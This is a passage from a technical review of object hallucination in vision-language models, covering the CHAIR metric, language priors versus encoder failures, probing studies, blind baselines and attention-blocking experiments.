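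$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR covers COCO's 80 object categories and treats synonyms as the same object. An object counts as present if it appears in the image's labels or one of the human captions.

The captioning models of 2018 were small recurrent networks trained on COCO, with visual features from a ResNet. Between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of their captions named an object that was not in the image. Training one model, TopDown, to raise its CIDEr score directly increased the score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also increased the share of captions with an absent object from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent.

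Many errors followed common phrasing. Most models hallucinated dining tables more than any other object, often after "sitting" or "top". TopDown added a nonexistent surfboard to its caption for a photograph of a man on a beach. Hallucinated objects also tended to appear late, on average as the sixth word of a nine-word caption, when the earlier words had narrowed down what was likely to follow.

Researchers still use CHAIR, but usually on much longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, and *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) sets the same limit for 500 COCO images. Their $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ scores are not comparable with those from 2018, because a longer text is more likely to contain an error. If 6 per cent of object mentions were wrong, independently of each other, about 12 per cent of captions with two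 mentions would contain an error, but 46 per cent of those with ten would. A model can also lower its score by mentioning fewer objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also measures how many of the objects present each caption includes.

Newer models still have this problem, as PaliGemma 2's detailed descriptions showed. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pictures of familiar objects with an expected part removed. The models often reported the part as present, sometimes even when an external tool's output indicated it was missing.

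### A weak encoder or a strong prior

Rohrbach and colleagues tried to trace the errors by comparing them with the predictions of two simpler models: an image classifier that used the same visual features as the captioning model, and a language model trained only on captions. In one example, the caption mentioned a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but there was no fork. The classifier had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but not a fork. The language model's first guess for the last word was "fork", which suggests that the error came from the language prior.

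Rohrbach and colleagues compared versions of the captioning model TopDown from which they had progressively removed components, including some of the visual input. The full version named absent objects in 10.8 per cent of its captions. The figure was 14.2 per cent without attention, and 25.7 per cent when the model received one averaged vector instead of features for separate regions. The versions that hallucinated more made errors more like the language model's, while those that hallucinated less made errors more like the classifier's. This pattern doesn't show that the language prior causes most hallucinations, because an error can match the prior when the visual side fails to supply anything better.

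Bayes' rule makes the interaction explicit. For two possible next words $a$ and $b$, given the same earlier words,

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \times \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid b)}$$

Suppose the man on the wave is riding a bodyboard and, without the image, the language model gives "surfboard" a probability of 0.60 and "bodyboard" 0.02 (these numbers are also invented). The prior favours the wrong word by 30 to 1. If the image tokens favour "bodyboard" by only 10 to 1, the model will still give "surfboard" the higher probability. A better encoder could correct the error by raising the evidence for "bodyboard" to 100 to 1, and so could a language model with a weaker prior for "surfboard".

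Real models seem to follow roughly this kind of rule, though with biases. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, fitted a two-parameter model that combines prior beliefs with evidence from text and images. The fitted model accurately predicted which source vision-language models would prefer under new combinations of degraded text and images. It also explains how a vision-language model can give visual evidence more weight but still follow the text, since the text may provide stronger evidence.

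### Whether the information is there and whether the model follows it

Such errors could also occur when the visual information reaches the language model intact but the model doesn't use it. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these two steps separately, using questions rather than captions.

Li and colleagues first used pictures of animals with an abnormal number of legs. Three models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B) scored close to zero on questions about these pictures. They froze each model and took the vectors at the image's positions after the language model's last layer. They then trained a six-layer network and an image generator, using only ordinary photographs from ImageNet, to rebuild the picture from those vectors. People who inspected the rebuilt pictures of the abnormal animals found the abnormal leg count in 93.4 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL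 and 97.8 per cent for each of the other two.

The last layer's output vectors at the image's positions are not used to write the answer. But each layer builds on the one before, so the leg count must also have been present in earlier layers, where the language model could access it while writing the answer. This is good evidence that the encoder did not lose the information. It is weaker evidence that the information was usable, because the rebuilding network may extract things that the language model's attention cannot. The test also concerns coarse features, and the rebuilt pictures lost fine texture.

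The second test, WhatIfVis, contains 3,049 examples in which the picture contradicts common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. Li and colleagues asked six models each question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. A model passed if it ranked the right answer above the other one both times. They then repeated the test, replacing the picture with a sentence that stated the same odd fact.

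| Average over six models | Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the evidence when told to | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Ignored the evidence when told to | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Did both | 14.7% | 43.4% |

A model choosing at random would pass about 25 per cent of the time. The models did worse with pictures because they rarely changed their answer. The averages imply that they preferred the same answer under both instructions in about 85 per cent of cases. They leaned towards the image on colour and size, but towards prior knowledge on counts, weights and settings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with sentences is not quite fair, because the sentence states the answer outright.

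Li and colleagues then changed the models' internal vectors along a single learned direction, with one setting to favour the image and another to favour prior knowledge. This raised the average pass rate to 37.7 per cent without any instruction in the prompt, while a random direction gave 5.9 per cent. The settings contained nothing about any particular picture, so the extra correct answers must have come from information the models already had. Fine-tuning raised the pass rate further, to 52.7 per cent, although counts and weights remained difficult.

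The prior does not always determine the answer when it conflicts with the picture. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models had to answer from prior knowledge when shown a picture that contradicted it. Their accuracy fell from 86 to 96 per cent without a conflict to 17.7 to 55.7 per cent with one, because they often reported what the picture showed. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, scored 21.7 per cent with a conflict. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues used similar conflicts, such as a blue strawberry, and found that predictions start from memorised knowledge and then shift towards the picture.

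### Descriptions of missing images

When there is no image, a model's response should point that out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this with 200 questions about images that they did not attach, in 20 categories from X-rays to licence plates. They called a response a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. An added instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate for most of them to between 90 and 100 per cent. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat interfaces.

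The answers could be very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5's answer was kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues came closest to testing captioning when they asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that were missing. They ran the prompt, which falsely stated that there was one attachment, 200 times for each of five image types. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and included melanoma and heart attacks. The language prior probably reflects what people write about more than what a typical image shows.

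Models can also answer many benchmark questions correctly without the image. GPT-J answered about a fifth of VQA2 questions this way, and newer models do the same on much harder tests. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with the image. The figures without the image are calculated from the numbers of correct answers in Asadi and colleagues' study.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
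|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

Random guessing among MedXpertQA-MM's five options would score 20 per cent. Asadi and colleagues state that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, but by these counts that is false for Gemini-3-Pro on the first two benchmarks.

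The blind score also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. If so, a blind baseline that tells the model to guess understates what the language model can do alone. Some of these patterns are specific to the benchmarks. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers about chest X-rays without the X-rays, beat both the leading vision-language models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

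*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* tested eight open models on nine question-answering benchmarks and found that larger models depended less on the image. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did as well or better with a short caption in place of the image. A caption also describes the picture, so this result doesn't mean the models could answer the questions without any information about the image.

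### Training first without images

Han and colleagues used blind answering as a training method. Before the usual visual instruction tuning, they tuned their two 7-billion-parameter models on the same kind of exercises without the images. They then trained and tested both models with images. The table shows how much the extra stage changed question-answering accuracy, in percentage points.

| Question group | Model with 33% reasoning text | Model with 52% reasoning text |
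|---|---|---|
| General | +1.24 | +1.31 |
| Text and charts | −0.72 | −1.03 |
| Knowledge | +1.95 | +2.23 |
| Vision-centric | +0.70 | +0.73 |

For knowledge questions, the blind stage helped about three times as much as the better mix of training text had. Han and colleagues give two explanations. The models may have learned the format of the exercises first, leaving the later stage for visual skills, or they may have become better at answering without using the image. The losses on text and charts favour the second explanation, because better command of the format should help with every kind of question, whereas the words on a sign or the values in a chart are hard to guess without the image. However, the comparison does not include a model that received the extra training on exercises with images.

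Han and colleagues advise against making the method standard because it could encourage models to describe images they haven't been given. They did not test captions, but their results suggest that a captioning model may also learn to rely on likely wording before it learns to use the picture.

### Words that the model could have guessed but read anyway

A blind baseline shows what a language model could have guessed, which is different from what it did guess when it had the image. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses a formula that makes the difference clear. Let $V$ be the image, $L$ the text so far and $Y$ the next word. The information that the image and text together provide about the word has four parts:

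$$I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is information that both sources provide, $U_V$ and $U_L$ are what only the image or only the text provides, and $S$ is what emerges only from the combination. Adding the image to the text contributes

$$I(V; Y \mid L) = U_V + S$$

This gain does not include $R$. In the surfing caption, both the picture and the words "riding a wave on a" point to a surfboard. Even if the model took "surfboard" entirely from the image tokens that cover the board, the gain would still be only 0.6 bits.

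The same problem affects *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), which labelled a response to a real image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. Even if a model correctly saw that lungs were healthy, its response would get this label if it would also have guessed that they were healthy. Probes could predict the labels from vectors inside the language models of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, but not from the encoder or connector. This does not rule out the encoder as a cause, because many of the comparisons used one image with two versions of a question, and the encoder, which processes only the image, gave the same output for both.

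Comparing a blind model with a sighted one can also overstate the role of vision. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, point out that the sighted model usually has extra trainable parameters, which may improve its score even if the visual features are irrelevant. They describe alternatives that keep the model the same and change its input, such as swapping images between test examples.

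The most direct way to test whether a single word depends on the image is to edit the image. An experimenter could replace the surfboard with a bodyboard, keep the wave, and generate a new caption. If the last word changed to "bodyboard", it must have depended on the image. If the model still wrote "surfboard", either the encoder did not encode the difference or the language model did not use it, and the experimenter would have to examine the encoder's vectors to find out which.

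## Comparing what the encoder represents with what the model says

When a vision-language model captions a photograph of a bodyboard "surfboard", an experimenter can test whether a probe trained on the encoder's vectors can tell the two boards apart. If it can, the encoder supplied the information and a later part of the model failed to express it. Several large studies have made this comparison, nearly always using questions about pictures rather than captions. They found that models often answer wrongly even when a simple method can extract the right answer from their encoders.

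### What a probe can show

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes at three places in a model: after the encoder, after the connector and after the language model's last layer. At each place they averaged the vectors for an image into a single vector $\bar{z}$ and fitted a logistic regression:

$$p(k \mid \bar{z}) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot \bar{z} + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot \bar{z} + b_j)}$$

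Here $k$ is a class, such as a breed of dog. Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w_k$ and $b_k$, not the vision-language model. The probe's score is its accuracy on images outside its training set. After the last layer, Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of the response rather than those at the image's positions, and this choice affects the results.

A probe has thousands of weights of its own, so it might learn a task that the model's vectors barely support. As a control, Chandhok and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. With LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy fell to about 5 per cent on dog breeds and 24 per cent on spatial relations, both close to chance. This control rules out a test so unbalanced that guessing the most common class would score well, but it is a weak check on the probe itself, because no classifier can predict random labels for new images. *A Failure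 of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026), a study of text inputs, used a stricter control in which probes were retrained on vectors from a language model with random weights. A probe that still did well there would be relying on crude features of the input that survive almost any processing. Merullo and colleagues' random encoders served the same purpose for images.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in a form that a linear classifier can extract. Suppose that a probe separates surfboards from bodyboards by how far an image token $h$ extends in a direction $w$, and that the language model uses only $Ah$, where $A$ is a matrix with $Aw = 0$. Then

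$$A(h + \alpha w) = Ah$$

for every number $\alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ can switch the probe's answer from one board to the other without affecting anything the language model computes. A failed probe is no more conclusive. The information may be there in a form that is not linear, or the averaging may have destroyed it.

### Naming the object in a photograph

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B by asking it what type of object was in each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. An answer counted as correct if it contained the name of the image's class, and 22.8 per cent did. LLaVA's encoder, CLIP-L, reached 74.8 per cent without any training on the task, by comparing each image's vector with the text vectors of the 1,000 class names.

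LLaVA-1.5 had the harder task. It had no list of names to choose from, and "dog" was a wrong answer for a beagle. To make the conditions more equal, Zhang and colleagues computed the probability that the model gave to each class name and took the most probable one, which raised accuracy to 35.3 per cent. They then ranked the names by

$$t \cdot p(\text{name} \mid \text{image, prompt}) + (1-t) \cdot p(\text{name} \mid \text{prompt})$$

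When $t$ is above 1, this formula penalises names to which the language model gives a high probability without the image. Accuracy rose to 47.6 per cent, the best result without further training. Some of the original deficit therefore came from wording and some from the language prior, but accuracy was still 27 points below the encoder's. On a dataset of car models, the same method raised accuracy from 0.0 to 48.8 per cent, so the original score had more to do with how the model phrased its answers than with which cars it could tell apart.

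A probe on the average of LLaVA-1.5's last-layer vectors identified 77.1 per cent of the ImageNet photographs. This is not directly comparable with the encoder's 74.8 per cent, because the probe was trained on ImageNet labels and CLIP-L was not. A linear classifier trained on CLIP-L's vectors reached 85.2 per cent, so accuracy fell by about eight points between the encoder and LLaVA-1.5's last layer.

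Zhang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 to write the class names, changing only the connector. Accuracy rose from 22.8 to 85.7 per cent, matching the trained classifier on CLIP-L. Since the encoder and language model were unchanged, neither a lack of visual information nor an inability to write the names can explain the earlier failure. But the result does not show that the language model did the recognising, because ImageNet's training set may be large enough to teach a two-layer connector much of the classification.

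Zhang and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to LLaVA-1.5's training data. The model was right 82.7 per cent of the time on classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times in that data, and 3.0 per cent on classes whose names occurred fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. CLIP-L's accuracy showed no such relation, so the rare classes were not simply harder to recognise. But frequent names also tend to be everyday words, and a model that answers "dog" for every breed would produce part of this correlation through its choice of words.

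Newer models do much better. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested several on 625 ImageNet classes, leaving out most of the wildlife that only experts can identify. They also had people relabel the images. About 38 per cent of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and the original label was wrong in almost 10 per cent. If a model's free answer was not a class name, they matched it to the nearest one. The table gives percentage accuracy.

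| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 62.0 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 64.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (contrastive encoder) | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| EVA-02 (classifier trained on ImageNet) | 90.1 | 90.0 |

Correcting the labels nearly halved the gap between GPT-4o and the best classifier. These vision-language models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be smaller in newer models. The format of the question mattered more than the labels. On a sample of 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o was right 99.6 per cent of the time when it chose from four options and the wrong ones were random, 90.7 per cent when the wrong ones were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7 per cent when it had to choose from all 1,000 names.

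*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) compared each model with its own encoder, which Kisel and colleagues did not do. It used questions with five similar options about objects, flowers, pets and food. Molmo answered 68.4 per cent correctly and its CLIP encoder 86.7 per cent. Qwen2-VL answered 87.9 per cent correctly, 4.6 points below its encoder. Both models use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 language model, so a large gap between model and encoder is not inevitable. Ghosh and colleagues think Qwen2-VL did better mainly because it had far more visual training, about 1.4 trillion tokens.

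They also trained their own LLaVA-style models with two encoders and several language models. DFN-CLIP is a larger and stronger contrastive encoder than LLaVA's usual CLIP. The scores are percentages on the same questions.

| Language model | Connector first trained on captions | With CLIP | With DFN-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | No | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | No | 61.4 | 66.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | Yes | 57.9 | 61.2 |
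| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 63.0 | 68.0 |

Without the caption stage, the better encoder raised the score by 0.1 points with Vicuna and 5.4 with Qwen2. An experimenter who tested only Vicuna would have concluded that the encoder hardly mattered. With the caption stage, the better encoder raised the score by 3.3 points with Vicuna and 5.0 with Qwen2. When Ghosh and colleagues trained the language model as well as the connector on captions, the best combination's score rose from 68.0 to 73.4 per cent. These scores are all from multiple-choice questions, but they show that a caption stage can determine whether a better encoder improves the model's output.

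### Where the answer gets lost

Chandhok and colleagues followed the same information through the whole model. The table shows percentage accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which chose its written answers from a list of options in the prompt.

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Response probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
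| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For breeds and species, accuracy fell by about four points at the connector and about 60 in the rest of the model. Vicuna without an image scored 11.6 per cent on the dogs and 7.7 on the birds, so LLaVA-1.5 was using the picture, but poorly. Chandhok and colleagues think the connector and language model saw too few relevant examples when they were trained together, since only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerns dog breeds. In LLaVA-NeXT, increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 per cent, though an encoder probe reached about 91 per cent at both sizes.

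The response probe's 30.0 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 77.1 per cent that Zhang and colleagues got from the last layer of the same model, on a test with many more classes. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of the response, which probably reflect the model's choice once it has written a word such as "terrier". This would explain why the response probe and the written answer have such similar scores on every task. Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors of the image and the prompt instead. They still got 76.9 per cent when they used only the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its first word. In their experiment, then, the information was present where the model chooses a word, but the model still chose the wrong one. The two studies also used different images and amounts of training data, which may account for the rest of the disagreement.

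For spatial relations the pattern reverses, and the written answers are more accurate than the encoder probe. On synthetic pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 63.0 per cent and its 13-billion-parameter version scored 74.0, while Vicuna without an image scored 25.6, about the same as guessing. The language model could get the arrangement only from the image tokens, so the encoder's vectors must have contained it. This is evidence against Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder fails to capture how objects are arranged.

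The encoder probe probably missed the spatial information for two reasons. First, averaging the patch vectors discards their positions, which the language model receives. Second, the probe had no access to the question. If a dog and a cat are side by side, "left" and "right" can both be correct, depending on which animal's position the question asks for. A probe that could tell only whether two objects were side by side or one above the other would be right half the time, and the encoder probes for all the models scored between 47 and 51 per cent. The written answers did not beat the encoder probe for every model, however. LLaVA-NeXT's were right only 37.6 per cent of the time.

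### Six tasks without the language model

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) joined each of four frozen encoders to Vicuna, training only the connector. They compared each combined model's answers with a direct readout, which gets answers from the encoder's vectors without a language model, mostly using fixed rules rather than trained probes.

In three of the six tasks, one image has a marked point and the model must choose the matching point from four lettered ones in a second image. The match may be the same spot in a scene under different light or from another angle (low-level matching), the same part of a different object (semantic correspondence), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The readout picks the point whose patch vector is most similar to the marked point's. In the other three tasks, the model must decide which of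 two objects is nearer the camera, which of two paintings matches the style of a third, or which of several pictures shows a different object. Only the depth task needed a trained readout.

Each cell below gives three percentages: the direct readout, the model's answer and the model's answer to a blank image.

| Task | DINOv2 | Encoder trained on ImageNet-1k labels | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 | 71.9 / 28.7 / 24.3 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 |
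| Semantic correspondence | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 42.8 / 30.4 / 31.6 | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 |
| Object affordance | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 | 38.0 / 17.8 / 16.8 | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 |
| Depth | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 | 87.0 / 64.0 / 59.3 | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 |
| Art style | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 | 74.4 / 53.0 / 44.0 | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 |
| Different object | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 | 48.2 / 31.1 / 31.3 | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 |

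Accuracy drops most with DINOv2. On low-level matching, answers read directly from its vectors are right 81.9 per cent of the time, but the model that receives those vectors does worse than random guessing among four letters. A score below chance suggests a bias, such as favouring one letter, and Fu and colleagues found that the models chose letters in similar proportions with and without an image. InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose encoders were trained further as part of the model, also did worse than direct readouts of their encoders in most cases.

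The ImageNet-trained encoder did better than CLIP on four of the six readouts. Its vectors could be used to match the same spot across two photographs, which is good evidence that classification pretraining doesn't necessarily remove the details that labels leave out. But once the encoder was part of a vision-language model, its advantage over CLIP shrank or disappeared on three of those four tasks.

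To locate the failure, Fu and colleagues applied the readouts for four tasks at each layer of the language model. The vectors at the image's positions remained useful through most layers, with the sharpest declines in the last one. The researchers then added as many as ten trainable vectors to the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples of each task, which gave only small gains. Finally, they separately fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with about 16.7 million trainable weights in every case. Tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks. It also made the model's choice of answer letters more balanced and increased its attention to the marked points on the matching tasks.

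This is compatible with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who closed the gap by training the connector alone, because the two tasks require different operations. Naming a beagle only requires the connector to turn the encoder's vectors for beagles into vectors that make the language model write "beagle". A LLaVA-style connector converts each vector separately, so it couldn't learn to compare two points. Comparing them requires attention, which the language model has.

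In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) repeated two of these tasks on more recent models, mainly LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They took their readouts from the language model's value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes from one position to another. These vectors do not depend on the question, because the image comes before it.

| Task | Readout right | Model right | Readout right, model wrong | Model right, readout wrong |
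|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 41.0% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Art style | 81.1% | 53.8% | 33.3% | 6.0% |
| Visual similarity | 91.1% | 79.3% | 18.5% | 6.7% |

On a third of the art-style questions, the value vectors indicated the right painting but the model chose the other one. With only two options, some of the readout's correct answers must be luck, but luck cannot explain its 27-point lead. The gap on semantic correspondence is much smaller than the one Fu and colleagues found with DINOv2, although the test images and encoders differ.

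Liu and colleagues also found that training can make visual information harder to extract. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder started as SigLIP and was trained further with the rest of the model. On semantic correspondence, the original SigLIP scored 41.6, and the image tokens from the retrained encoder and connector scored 36.9. The best value vectors inside the language model scored 46.1. The language model had apparently reorganised the information so that it was easier to extract, though the comparison favours the value vectors because their score is the best from all the language model's layers and attention heads.

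### Blurring the part that matters

To test whether models use the information in their encoders, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured the shift in the model's prediction of the next token:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{\sigma}, q)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $x_\sigma$ the blurred image and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhang tested six models, from LLaVA-1.5-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B, on three question-answering benchmarks. The VSI was below 0.05 for between 40 and 97 per cent of the examples, depending on the model and benchmark, which means that blurring the image had almost no effect in those cases.

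Zhang then took 83 examples on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes were right 72 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' most likely answer token changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of the same examples. Zhang concludes that the encoders represented the blur but the language models did not use that information.

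This result is partly due to Zhang choosing examples where Qwen3-VL's predictions had barely moved. That guaranteed its low rate of change, and models tend to be insensitive to the same examples. A model may also detect a blur without needing to change its answer. If asked whether there is a spoon on the table, a model that can still make out the spoon should give the same answer. When Zhang blurred the whole picture, only 6 per cent of a sample of Qwen3-VL's predictions stayed nearly the same.

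Insensitivity does not always go with errors, either. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5 per cent of its least sensitive fifth of examples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. The pattern was reversed on MMVP, a test of basic visual details, where it was wrong on 15.0 per cent of the least sensitive fifth and 25.0 per cent of the most sensitive. Zhang also found six more telling examples, in which three models each gave a wrong answer with over 99 per cent confidence that hardly changed when the relevant part of the picture was blurred.

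Liu and colleagues intervened inside the model instead. They found image positions whose attention keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a position receives, were nearly the same for every picture. When they prevented the text from attending to these positions in LLaVA-OneVision's last ten layers, the model's POPE score rose from 78.1 to 81.2. This showed, as no probe could have, that the model had been using these vectors and that they had been making its answers worse.

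### Whether the comparison is fair

A direct readout has advantages that a general-purpose model lacks. The classifier on CLIP-L's vectors was trained on more than a million labelled photographs to separate a fixed set of 1,000 categories, whereas LLaVA-1.5 was asked a question in plain English. The difference between their scores therefore reflects both how much information LLaVA-1.5 lost and how little training it had on the task. When both were trained on ImageNet, the gap disappeared (85.2 and 85.7 per cent).

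Five of Fu and colleagues' six readouts had no training, so lack of practice cannot explain most of their results. But the researchers chose a calculation to suit each task. For low-level matching, the readout started with the exact coordinates of five points and a rule for comparing them. The model had to find the marks in the pictures, connect them with their letters, work out from the question which kind of match to look for, and then compare the points. Failing any of the first three steps could reduce its score to chance, even if it could compare the points perfectly well. Attention to the marked points increased after fine-tuning, which suggests that finding them was part of the difficulty. Prompt tuning was meant to test whether the models had simply misunderstood the task, but ten learned vectors may be too few to teach all of these steps.

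The 81.9 per cent readout shows that the encoder's vectors contained enough information for that score, so a lack of information in them did not keep the model's answers near chance. Given the objection, however, it does not show that a language model ought to reach 81.9 per cent, or that the whole gap comes from the model failing to use information. The unequal conditions are also partly realistic for captioning, because someone who asks for a description of a photograph does not supply a list of categories or the coordinates of the objects.

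### Vague captions from precise encoders

An encoder's vectors can distinguish a beagle from a basset hound even when the caption mentions only a dog, so a poor caption is weak evidence of a poor encoder. Krojer and colleagues got poor captions with DINOv2, but its vectors may still have held the content. Fu and colleagues' readouts suggest that the vectors did hold spatial detail, but in an unsuitable form. For categories, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that EVA-CLIP, a contrastive encoder trained on over 2 billion samples, was no better than DINOv2 at fine-grained classification and retrieval. DINOv2 seems to separate kinds of object well enough, but its training included no captions to connect those kinds to words.

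How much this loss matters depends on the caption. Short captions mostly name common objects, and on these LLaVA-1.5 lost little between the encoder probe (98.0 per cent) and its answers (93.6 per cent). "A dog on a sofa" is accurate whatever the breed, and the usual reference captions seldom name one, so losing the breed would barely lower the CIDEr score. Hardly any caption requires matching points between two photographs. Counting comes up more often, and on counting tasks LLaVA-1.5 fell from 93.0 per cent at the encoder to 81.0 per cent in its answers. The losses should be most noticeable in detailed descriptions, which people expect to be specific.

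One of these experiments did score captions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write short captions that named each image's class, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass". They trained LLaVA-1.5's connector on these captions and checked whether the model's captions for new images contained the right class name. The last two columns compare training on these captions with training on the class names alone.

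| Dataset | Answers before training | Captions after training on captions | Answers after training on class names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 5.9% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| Car models | 0.0% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| 101 kinds of object | 47.1% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

The first column is based on answers to questions, so part of the improvement may be a change in phrasing. Even so, the frozen encoder's output contained enough information to name most of the flowers and cars, and retraining the connector was enough to get those names into captions. Zhang and colleagues checked captions only for the correct name, so a caption that correctly identified a guinea pig would have passed even if it also mentioned grass that wasn't in the picture.

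## Blocking attention in the encoder, in the language model, and in both

A patch of fur in a photograph could belong to a cat's ear, its paw or a rug, so a model has to relate it to the rest of the picture to identify it. Both the encoder and the language model can do this through attention. Takishita, Gala and colleagues tested which one does in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025). They blocked attention in the encoder, in the language model, and in both.

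They tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes (7 and 13 billion parameters), BakLLaVA, which has Mistral 7B as its language model, and TinyLLaVA, whose language model has only 1.1 billion parameters. All of these models use LLaVA's usual encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers.

### Scoring a cat's ear

The test set has 567 photographs with 2,840 outlined parts, such as a cat's ear or a horse's hoof. Each photograph contains exactly one target, a person or one of six kinds of animal, which fills at least a fifth of the picture. Takishita and colleagues also masked the target and had the model write a caption. If the caption still mentioned the target, they dropped the photograph, because the model could guess the target from the background alone.

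The models received the image without a question. To find out what they made of each patch, Takishita and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. It takes the vector $h_i$ at the position of patch $i$, in any layer of the language model, and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into word probabilities:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i)\big)$$

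The matrix $U$ has one row for each item in the vocabulary $V$. After adding together variants such as "leg" and "legs", they ranked all the items by probability and turned the rank of the correct part name into a score:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\log(\mathrm{rank}_i)}{\log |V|}$$

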